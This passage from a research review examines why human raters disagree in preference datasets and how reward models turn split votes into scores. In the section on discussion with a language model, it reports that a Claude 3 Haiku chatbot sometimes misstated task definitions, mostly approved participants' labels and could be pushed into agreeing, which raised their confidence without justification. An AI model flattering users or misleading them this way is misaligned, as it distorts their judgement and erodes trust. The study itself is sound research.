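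The sharply divided pairs are better evidence for legitimate disagreement, because people who are nearly indifferent should seldom express strong and opposite preferences. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) provides further examples from native Arabic speakers, who rated the cultural appropriateness of responses from 1 to 5. The researchers picked out the 50 responses with the most disagreement, so it is less striking that each received both a 1 and a 5. But they found no sign of implausibly fast work and could name a plausible reason for each split. The response to a request for a Facebook post about the harms of the hijab scored 5, 5 and 1, and raters differed over how to judge a refusal. A story about a woman who shares her inheritance equally with her infant brother scored 1, 1 and 5, because raters disagreed about how far to judge it as fiction.

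The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Zhang and colleagues make. Only a minority of split votes involve responses with visible errors, but nobody has measured how many of the rest come from raters' lasting preferences and how many from inconsistency.

### What raters give as their reasons

Several newer datasets include explanations that the raters wrote when they voted. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected direct comparisons of the responses in HelpSteer2, each with a written justification. They selected one justification for each of 6,618 pairs and used a language model to classify the topics in it. Helpfulness came up in 77.5 per cent of the justifications, correctness in 61.4, coherence in 30.3 and verbosity in 23.6. Qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness came up in only 5.9 per cent.

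Correctness seems more important here than in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, where verbosity was a more common cause of disagreement than error. The two results are compatible because the justifications cover all kinds of pairs, including those on which raters agreed. Raters may often agree in choosing the more accurate response, and disagree mainly when both responses are accurate. Wang and colleagues' analysis cannot confirm this because it includes only justifications from raters whose vote matched the final label. It excludes the dissenters' reasons, which matter most for explaining a split. The full collection has 24,698 justifications, an average of 2.7 per pair, so a researcher could compare what raters on opposite sides wrote about the same two responses.

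The guidelines probably influenced these reasons as well. They ranked following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also told raters to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal, so a rater who simply liked the longer one had an incentive to justify the choice by its completeness. Wang and colleagues counted keywords in HelpSteer3-Preference and found that 31.2 per cent of justifications mentioned length or detail. The figure was highest for programming tasks, at 38 per cent, which they attribute to guidelines that asked raters to check whether the code had enough comments.

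A rater's stated reason can be honest but incomplete. *Judging with Confidence* summarises psychological research on why people with the same evidence reach different judgements. They may define the problem differently, weigh the same considerations differently, or have different ideas about how the evidence arose. Two raters can both write "more accurate" even if only one of them would accept a small error in exchange for a clearer answer.

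Raters can also look for their own mistakes. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their labels alongside the other raters' choices, corrected the errors they noticed, and classified each disagreement. Some disagreements were only nominal because several answers were right, some followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment, and there were others that the raters could not explain in any of these ways. This procedure can find mistakes that an outside reader would miss, but a rater who sees that everyone else chose differently may give in and call a defensible judgement an error.

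### Asking the same raters in a different way

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups sources of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the raters. A taxonomy drawn from finished datasets can reveal little about the task's effect on disagreement, because all the raters of a given dataset used the same form. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this effect by having the same people judge the same responses in two formats.

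The study used 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 raters were graduate students in computer science, and two of them judged each pair. In one format, raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose one or neither, then marked the difference as small or large. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled. The instructions used the word "quality" and, by design, did not define it.

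Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. But raters disagreed about different items in the two formats. The correlation between the size of the disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The groups of items with the largest disagreements in each format overlapped by 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with somewhat more than 0.1 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

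The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because two raters are too few to show whether an item is divisive. Suppose raters are evenly split on half the items and split 90 to 10 on the other half. Two random raters would disagree on 50 per cent of the first half and 18 per cent of the second. If new pairs of raters then repeated the same task, disagreements in the two rounds would have a correlation of only 0.11, even though half the items are divisive. Dsouza and Kovatchev used the same raters both times, which should raise the correlation if the raters' views are stable.

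Raters' views do not seem to have been very stable. A rater's separate scores implied the same preference as that rater's direct choice in 60 per cent of cases, counting "neither" as a third option. Two different raters making direct choices agreed in 59 per cent. The gap is somewhat larger in weighted kappa, which was 0.50 for the same rater across formats and 0.40 for different raters. The change of format may have altered raters' judgements, or the raters may have been inconsistent anyway. A control group that did the same task twice would distinguish the two explanations.

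*HelpSteer2-Preference* also gives evidence that the format matters. Raters scored responses on a five-point scale and then compared them directly. When two responses had the same overall helpfulness score, the combined vote still favoured one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

Changing the format did not resolve the disagreements in the 720 pairs. When Dsouza and Kovatchev added the preferences implied by the separate scores to the direct choices, the most disputed items still had no clear label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero when raters agree no more than they would by chance, rose from −0.69 to −0.11 on those items. Part of the rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected the items for disagreement.

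A better test would need more raters per item. Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the responses. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can check whether someone who favours a short answer to one prompt also favours short answers to others. By design, its responses differ more from one another than a model's usual answers do, so its rate of split votes is not directly comparable with the rates in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

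## Whether more information or discussion reduces disagreement

Most evidence on whether information and discussion reduce disagreement comes from tasks other than comparing two responses. One large study analysed physicians' judgements of medical answers, and several experiments gave raters more context or had them discuss short texts.

### How physicians' judgements vary

HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating how well language models answer questions about health. A physician reads a model's response and decides whether it meets a criterion, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. Such yes-or-no judgements of single responses probably leave less room for taste than a choice between two responses. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each combining a prompt,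 a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated variance components, which divide the variance of the labels among its sources. They recorded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and treated each label $y$ as a sum:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average label, $a$ is the physician's usual distance from that average, $b$ is the criterion's usual distance from it, and $e$ is the residual, which covers everything else. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the label.

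| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

To interpret these shares, they used three categories from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein on unwanted variation in professional judgement:

- **Level noise:** some physicians are stricter than others on average.
- **Pattern noise:** a physician is stricter or more lenient than usual about particular cases.
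- **Occasion noise:** the same physician would judge the same case differently at another time.

Level and pattern noise are forms of persistent disagreement, and occasion noise is rater inconsistency. The categories are new to much of medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a 2025 review, found 14 studies of medical decisions that fit these categories, but none discussed noise as a concept.

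Borgohain and Mariathas treat the physician share as level noise and the residual as pattern and occasion noise combined. But the model has no term for the individual case, so if every physician agrees that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two labels also goes into the residual.

The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual variance comes from differences between cases and how much from disagreement within them. For a yes-or-no label, the variance $p(1-p)$ is half the probability $2p(1-p)$ that two raters disagree. Two physicians disagreed about 22 per cent of the time, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, which leaves 0.07 for differences between cases. The criterion accounts for 0.03 of that. The remaining 0.04 is more than a quarter of the 0.15 residual.

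By the same calculation, level noise makes up only about 4 per cent of the variance within cases, so retraining or removing the strictest and most lenient physicians would achieve little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. How physicians apply particular criteria seems to matter more than their general strictness. A term for how each physician applies each criterion accounted for more than half of the 15.8 per cent attributed to the criterion, but the residual did not change.

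Disagreement was also hard to predict. Physicians disagreed about as often inside their apparent specialty as outside it, although the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received. A model that used response length, the wording of the criterion and similar features predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on numerical representations of the full text were no better than chance.

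### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern came from tags that a separate group of physicians had agreed on for 711 of the prompts. The tags record whether a prompt involves reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, or only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
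| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06), while irreducible uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). Another set of tags, covering 3,230 cases, recorded whether the prompt gave enough context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3 per cent of cases without enough context and 25.8 per cent of cases with enough.

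The physicians agreed just as often when the medical answer was uncertain. They were judging a response, not predicting what would happen to a patient. If a user asks whether a supplement prevents colds and the trials conflict, physicians may have different hunches about the supplement and still agree that a good response should explain that the evidence is mixed. But if a user asks how much of a painkiller to take without giving an age or mentioning other medicines, physicians may disagree because they fill in the missing details differently. One may imagine a healthy adult and accept a standard dose, while another may expect the response to ask for details first.

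Uncertainty about the world is therefore separate from uncertainty about the next label. Raters may give nearly unanimous labels on a question that nobody can answer, and they may split on one with a simple answer if the question omits a fact they need. A developer cannot infer from a split vote that the question is hard.

The tags explain only 3.4 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement would remain even with better prompts. The figure is low partly because individual yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict. Even when prompts had missing information, physicians agreed on 72 per cent of cases, so the tag is a poor guide to any single case. Missing information could have a larger effect on the overall rate. If clearer prompts cut disagreement in these cases from 28.0 to about 13.3 per cent, disagreement across all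 the tagged cases would fall from 19.2 to 13.3 per cent, or by almost a third.

That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. The study cannot establish this because it was observational, and nobody added the missing facts and asked the physicians again. Prompts with missing information may also differ from the others in other ways, such as the criteria that physicians applied to them. For example, a criterion about asking for more context might be harder to judge than one about stating a fact correctly. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explains 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in disagreement, which is at least as much as the tags explain. Differences between criteria could therefore account for some of the extra disagreement.

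The data also cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a slide with atypical cells repeated their diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would persist however complete the prompts were. Finally, 94 per cent of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one vote against one, which cannot show whether one physician holds a rare view or the profession is evenly divided.

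### Giving raters more context

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) provides the experimental comparison that HealthBench lacks. Evaluators chose between pairs of responses to underspecified queries, with and without added context. Context raised agreement between human evaluators by about 3 to 5 percentage points and agreement between language models acting as judges by about 3 to 10 points. The direction fits the HealthBench result, but the human gain is small for queries chosen because they lacked information. Either the added context left out what divided people, or they disagreed mainly for other reasons.

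A developer could save effort by adding context only to the items where raters need it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way to find those items by having raters mark a range of acceptable values on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range suggests that the rater finds the item ambiguous, while narrow ranges at different points on the scale suggest that raters are confident but disagree.

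Each rater $i$ marks a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale of length 1, and an item's ambiguity is the raters' average width $u_i - l_i$. To measure agreement, Chen and Zhang took the share of each rater's range that overlaps with another rater's range. Wide ranges often overlap by chance, so they subtracted the share expected if the other range were placed at random, which equals that range's width. They summed these differences for each rater, averaged the sums across raters, and reversed the sign to get a disagreement score.

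For example, suppose one rater marks 0.1 to 0.2 and another marks 0.7 to 0.9. The average width is 0.15. Because the ranges do not overlap, the chance-corrected values are 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for the first rater and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for the second. The disagreement score is the average of these values with the sign reversed, which is 0.15. If both raters had marked 0.1 to 0.2, each would have a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the score would be −0.9.

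Chen and Zhang had raters judge the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Five people rated each item in each condition, and every condition had new raters. To provide context, they added a sentence using each word, or the earlier comment that the rated comment replied to. Among the most ambiguous 10 per cent of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments.

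Ten per cent of 50 is only five items, and items chosen for an extreme score tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed. This effect could make the reductions look larger than they were. It cannot easily explain the whole reduction, because Chen and Zhang also gave other raters the same items with new guidelines instead of context, and ambiguity did not fall significantly.

Across all 50 items, context reduced ambiguity in both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.06 per cent for word pairs and 3.54 per cent for comments. Neither rise was statistically significant, but an increase is plausible because raters who can see what a comment was replying to may become more certain of their own views and disagree more about what counts as toxic.

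Context also sometimes increased ambiguity. Raters became less confident in their judgments of the words "bank" and "money" after they saw an example sentence about the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang regard the wider ranges as an improvement because the raters had overlooked a real second meaning. A developer who measured success only by rater agreement would have counted the change as a failure.

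### Discussion and accuracy

Context adds facts that no rater had, whereas discussion lets raters share what some of them already noticed. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared discussion on two tasks, only one of which had official answers. The study recruited 316 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work.

In the more objective task, workers read a sentence and decided whether it expressed that a person had lived or died in a place. Official guidelines settled the answer for 25 of the 40 sentences. In the subjective task, workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. The researchers chose 40 reviews on which five earlier raters had split three to two. The study had four stages, an hour apart:

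1. Workers labelled ten items alone and marked the words that supported their answers.
2. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed the disputed items in a text chat.
3. The groups continued the discussion, and each worker then privately chose a final label or called the case "irresolvable".
4. Workers saw one another's final choices and explained why the group had or had not agreed.

After some workers dropped out, 308 groups remained: 206 that began split two against one and 102 that began split one against one. A group counted as having resolved a case only if all its members chose the same one of the two labels.

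Groups were less likely to resolve a case when more members called it subjective, said that people defined the category differently, or saw contradictory evidence in the text. This fits the idea that discussion corrects oversights better than it changes tastes. But members gave these reasons after discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be more likely to call the question subjective. The type of task made no statistically significant difference. If anything, groups resolved sarcasm cases more often, even though sarcasm has no official definition.

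Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported relations that were correct with the share of real relations that workers found. Workers who discussed the sentences scored significantly higher afterward than before. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one of 26 workers who saw how others had voted and one of 24 who did not. Neither group improved significantly.

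The comparison with the group of 26 is the best evidence that reasons mattered, because those workers could have followed the majority as easily as the workers who talked. But with so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of seeing the votes. The researchers also excluded answers of "irresolvable" from the score. If workers chose that option mostly when they would otherwise have been wrong, accuracy would have risen without anybody learning the right answer.

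The improvement looks smaller in a later analysis of the same data. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy across 1,003 labels on 21 sentences with official answers rose from 47.16 per cent before discussion to 48.86 per cent afterwards. Some of these labels were never discussed because the workers had agreed, so the figures measure the change across the whole dataset and would understate any gain among the labels that were discussed.

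Most errors were false positives. Before the discussion, about half of all labels marked a relation as present when the official answer was that it was absent, and the share was almost the same afterwards. Raters can easily infer too much from a sentence. For example, they had to decide whether a sentence reporting that Litvinenko had died of poisoning in his home in London expressed that he lived there. When most raters make the same kind of inference, many groups will contain nobody who objects to it. Groups were also less likely to resolve a case correctly when members thought it needed expertise.

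### Discussion with a language model

Khadar and colleagues replaced the group with a chatbot built on Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. The chatbot held a Socratic dialogue with raters, asking them to state a claim, give evidence and consider other readings. The researchers told it not to use outside knowledge so that it would not supply the answer. Each of 133 participants labelled one review and one sentence from the 2018 study, discussed both with the chatbot, and then labelled them again.

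On the sentences with official answers, accuracy rose from 53.52 to 64.79 per cent, but this was a rise from 38 to 46 correct labels out of only 71. Participants changed 23.85 per cent of their labels on the sentence task, compared with 7.63 per cent in the 2018 data. On the sarcasm task, they changed 6.15 per cent, compared with 11.44 per cent for the 2018 workers, but this difference was not statistically significant.

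The gain in accuracy came entirely from participants answering "not expressed" more often. Wrong claims that a relation was expressed fell from 25 to 16, while missed relations rose from eight to nine. The official answer was "not expressed" for 45 of the 71 labels, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right on 63 per cent of them, almost as many as the participants got right after their discussions. The participants may have learned to apply the definition more carefully, or only become more reluctant to say that a sentence expressed a relation.

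The chat logs give some support to the less flattering explanation. The chatbot occasionally told participants, incorrectly, that a sentence had to state a relation explicitly, and some changed their labels as a result. In one case, it recommended "not expressed" outright. Khadar and colleagues found more cases in which it corrected a participant's misunderstanding of the task, and describe serious failures as rare.

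Participants also became much more confident. Across both tasks, the share of labels they marked "very sure" rose from 57.5 to 85.3 per cent, while the 2018 workers' share rose only from 65.7 to 66.4. Confidence rose significantly on the sarcasm task too, where nobody could check whether it was justified. In its most common type of message, the chatbot approved the participant's label, and some participants said they felt validated. Others complained that the chatbot was an echo chamber or that they could push it into agreeing. People are likely to feel surer after someone restates and approves their argument, whether or not the argument is good.

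Khadar and colleagues compared their chatbot participants with workers in human groups, whom another team had recruited from a different website seven years earlier, so people were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. The chatbot may be the better discussion partner, but differences in the workers, schedule or payment could also explain the result. The study also measured changes in individual labels, not whether raters came to agree with one another.

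### Guidelines written after a discussion

Discussion can also change the instructions for later raters. In *Judgment Sieve*, groups of two or three people discussed items on which their ranges differed, then proposed a general guideline to settle similar cases. One group proposed that antonyms such as light and dark should count as similar words, and another that criticism of policies, as opposed to people, should not count as toxic. Chen and Zhang gave the collected guidelines to new raters, so social pressure within the discussion could not explain any change in the ratings.

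For the 10 per cent of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced the disagreement score by 22.2 per cent for word pairs and 11.2 per cent for comments. Across all items, average disagreement rose slightly, but the change was not significant. The guidelines were often narrow or left room for new arguments. For instance, a rule that condescending comments are toxic still requires raters to decide whether a comment is condescending.

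The ratings may have become closer only because raters were applying a rule, as with an instruction to prefer shorter responses, and not because anyone now thinks of light and dark differently. The guidelines also made individual raters less certain about the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by drawing attention to kinds of similarity they had not considered.

Chen and Zhang then simulated the full workflow by adding context to the most ambiguous items and guidelines to the most disputed of the remaining items. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. Some decline was likely even if the interventions had no effect, because the simulation selected items with extreme scores and replaced those scores with new measurements. Matching the remedy to the kind of uncertainty is sensible, and the results for individual interventions support it, but the simulation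 does not show that the matching itself works.

### What convergence proves

When raters agree after a discussion, one of them may have pointed out an error, or some may have given in. A simple calculation shows why agreement alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose three raters each have a 47 per cent chance of being right, about the initial accuracy in the 2018 data, and their errors are independent. If the minority always gives in, every group becomes unanimous, but the group is right only when at least two members were right to begin with:

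$$0.47^3 + 3 \times 0.47^2 \times 0.53 = 0.455$$

Agreement has risen to 100 per cent, but accuracy has fallen slightly. If each rater had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the same conformity would raise accuracy to 78 per cent. Even a gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning unless it exceeds the gain from a majority vote on the original labels, which the developer could calculate at lower cost without any discussion.

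Schaekermann and colleagues tried to test for conformity in groups that began split two against one. They found no significant difference in number between cases resolved in the majority's favour and all other outcomes combined, and concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other outcomes included cases that stayed unresolved. If half the groups adopted the majority's label, 45 per cent remained divided and 5 per cent adopted the dissenter's label, the test would still find no significant difference, although groups had adopted the majority's label ten times as often as the dissenter's.

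As safeguards, workers used pseudonyms, made their final choices privately and could declare a case irresolvable. But the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus for each disputed case in which the whole group chose the correct expert answer. Since few cases had an expert answer, they eventually paid every group that agreed on one of the two labels. The bonus therefore gave workers a reason to agree, whatever they thought of the review.

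Showing raters an authoritative answer has an even stronger effect. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which groups solve chess puzzles, twelve trainees labelled what the speaker was doing in each of 34 remarks, saw a reference set of labels, and revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4 to 92.3 per cent. The researchers warn against reading the second figure as independent reliability, because it measures how far trainees responded to the reference.

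Where no correct answer exists, as with many differences of taste, discussion cannot be judged by whether it makes raters more accurate. It can also produce agreement within groups while barely reducing disagreement between them. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response A because they like brevity, and groups of three always adopt their majority's choice. About 65 per cent of the groups will become unanimous for A and 35 per cent for B. Two raters from the same group will always agree, but two raters from different groups will agree only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for any two raters before discussion.

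A developer could detect conformity by having several groups discuss the same pair of responses. If one response contains an error that a few raters can explain, most groups with such a rater should reach the same answer, even if that rater starts in the minority. If groups unanimously choose different responses, conformity or the luck of who joined each group is a better explanation. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 groups discuss each of their ten most ambiguous items per task and published the discussions, so other researchers could make this comparison with existing data. Asking raters again in private some weeks later would also help, since a rater who only gave in may return to their original choice.

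Raters can also discuss a disagreement without having to resolve it. When the raters for *ToxiREX* reviewed their own labels, most of the genuine disagreements that remained after corrections were subjective. The raters had usually interpreted a comment differently, and they accepted one another's labels as valid. They fundamentally rejected another rater's reading, or could not otherwise classify the difference, on 0 to 9 per cent of comments, depending on the type of label. A similar review of preference pairs would let a developer correct the labels that raters themselves consider mistakes and keep the disagreements in which raters understand each other but still prefer different responses.

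## What a standard reward model does with a split vote

When a vote is split, the scores a standard reward model learns depend on whether the developer trains on all the votes or only on the majority's choice.

### From votes to scores

Let $q$ be the share of votes for A, and let $d = r_A - r_B$ be A's lead in score. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a share $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ of raters will choose A. Training minimises a loss, which grows as the predicted share moves away from the votes:

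$$L(d) = -q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln(1-\sigma(d))$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - q$. Training therefore raises A's lead while the predicted share is below $q$ and lowers it while the predicted share is above $q$. It settles where the two are equal, at

$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a 60/40 vote, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The votes enter the loss only through $q$, so the gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards A and chooses it six times in ten, or 60 per cent of raters always choose A and the other 40 per cent always choose B.

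If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A, $q$ becomes 1. The slope is then $\sigma(d) - 1$, which is negative for every $d$, so a larger lead always lowers the loss. The loss falls from 0.51 at a lead of 0.41 to 0.11 at 2.2 and 0.01 at 4.6.

A pair's own majority label would let the lead grow without limit, but other pairs usually limit it, because a reward model gives similar scores to similar responses. Suppose thousands of pairs differ only in length, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the longer response in each. Panels of five would produce a majority for the longer response in 68.3 per cent of the pairs, so a model trained on majority labels would learn a lead of 0.77 instead of the 0.41 that matches the 60 per cent split. With panels of 101, the longer response would win in about 98 per cent of the pairs, and the lead would be about 3.9. Adding raters and then taking the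 majority would therefore exaggerate the preference even more.

### Majority labels and soft labels

A soft label avoids this exaggeration because it records $q$ itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as a way to preserve valid disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters systematically disagree, their vote shares estimate the label probabilities far better than any one vote does, and are therefore a better training target.

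A developer can also use every vote as a separate training example. The total loss from six votes for A and four for B is exactly ten times the loss for a soft label of 0.6, so both methods have the same minimum. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) confirmed this on photographs with many labels each. Calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was 0.019 for both methods and 0.082 for training on majority votes. With only a few labels per photograph, methods that used single labels predicted the spread of human labels better than training on soft labels did. This may matter for preference pairs, which rarely have more than five votes.

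Developers who have already trained on majority labels can correct much of the resulting error afterwards. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) used cyberbullying comments whose severity had each been judged by five raters, and compared the predicted share of raters giving each rating with the actual share. It measured the difference with the Brier score, a squared error, so lower is better. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Rescaling its predictions to fit the raters' shares reduced this to 0.144, and combining rescaling with training on the shares reduced it only slightly further, to 0.137. Even a perfect model would have scored about 0.069, because five raters are only a sample of the people who might have judged the comment.

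*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels in reward models. Soft labels led to smaller differences in score, as the formula predicts. When the training data came from MultiPref, soft labels also did better on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, with an accuracy of 59.3 per cent and a Brier score of 0.236, compared with 57.1 per cent and 0.295 for majority labels. The majority-label model's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting an even split.

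The same majority-label model did better on RewardBench, where most pairs have one clearly better response. Its accuracy was 75.9 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for soft labels, and its Brier score was also slightly better. Confident predictions do little harm when nearly everyone would agree. But among models trained on HelpSteer3 data, soft labels did slightly better on both benchmarks.

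Soft labels correct the size of the difference between two scores, but they don't reveal its cause. As Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking that difference, so a difference of 0.41 could still come from raters who were nearly indifferent or from raters who firmly disagreed with each other.

### Tests on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when raters disagree about them than when raters agree. They built Bradley–Terry models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one model on majority labels and another on every individual label, then tested both on 500 new pairs. They also tested two larger public reward models on MultiPref.

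The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. A pair counts as agreed if no rater rejected the majority's choice, and as a tie if most raters called it one. The last column gives the AUROC for using a small lead to identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Agreed pairs | Ties | AUROC for diverging pairs |
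|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters), on MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |

All five AUROC values are slightly below chance, so a small lead did not predict that raters would disagree. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' leads on diverging pairs were similar to those on agreed pairs, even after training on all the labels. The other public model, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.400. Its scores are on a different scale, and its average lead was 7.33 on agreed pairs and 3.48 on ties.

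Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. With combined ratings as the target, the average difference between a pair's two predicted ratings was 1.57 on agreed pairs and 0.86 on ties. It was 1.22 on all diverging pairs and higher, at 1.34, on the subset where raters had significant preferences in both directions.

The figures for ties look worse than they are. Because the researchers always took the probability of the response with the higher score, the average cannot fall below 0.5. If a model's leads on ties were just noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average would be 0.67, about the same as in the table. Ties also make small leads ambiguous, because a developer cannot tell from a small lead whether raters would disagree or have no preference.

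The calculation with $q$ applies to pairs whose votes the model has seen, but the test used new pairs, which may be why training on all labels didn't help as the calculation implied it should. To give a new pair the right lead, the model has to predict from the text that raters will disagree, which was also difficult with the physicians' judgements in HealthBench. Consistent with this explanation, training on all labels in MultiPref made the model less confident even on pairs where raters agreed, lowering its average probability on them from 0.79 to 0.67. Rescaling the scores would have the same limitation, because it shrinks all the leads without changing their order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

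### Hidden context and the Borda count

The single score also has to combine the preferences of raters who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity, a passing error of judgement or the instructions the rater received. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average share of the vote against each of the other responses.

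The reason is visible in the slope of the loss. For one pair, training stops when the predicted share equals the actual share. With many responses, each score affects several pairs at once, and training stops when the differences between predicted and actual shares add up to zero for each response $a$:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, and the right side determines the Borda count, so scores and Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited votes, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

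With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters gain 1 unit of benefit from A compared with B, while 40 per cent gain 10 units from B compared with A. Everyone votes for the response that benefits them more, so A wins 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. But A's average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4. No method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such votes, as Shirali and colleagues show with examples and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove.

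They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If the developer trains on their votes, the chatbot will mention the grant less often. Most users will find its answers slightly more useful, while some low-income students will miss information they need to afford college.

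The 1 and the 10 assume a common unit of benefit. Since Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, many economists have doubted that anyone can measure different people's gains on the same scale. Counting votes avoids the problem by giving every rater the same weight, though this is also a choice about whose interests count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who wanted to use average benefit would also need a measure that raters couldn't inflate by claiming to care ten times as much.

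With more than two responses, the Borda count can also disagree with the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a response that beats every other response head to head may not rank first. For example, suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average share is 0.6. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for an average of 0.7. Solving the equations for these votes puts B ahead of A by 0.31, so the model predicts that only 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B. Without the comparisons with C, which every rater considers worse than B, A would lead B by 0.41.

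The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, leaving A in first place. To plan this well, raters would need to know how others vote, and in most preference datasets they have little chance to find out.

Real training differs from the theorem. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, and the responses it produces change during training. Raters never compare most of the possible pairs. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the training method's tendency than to any particular score.

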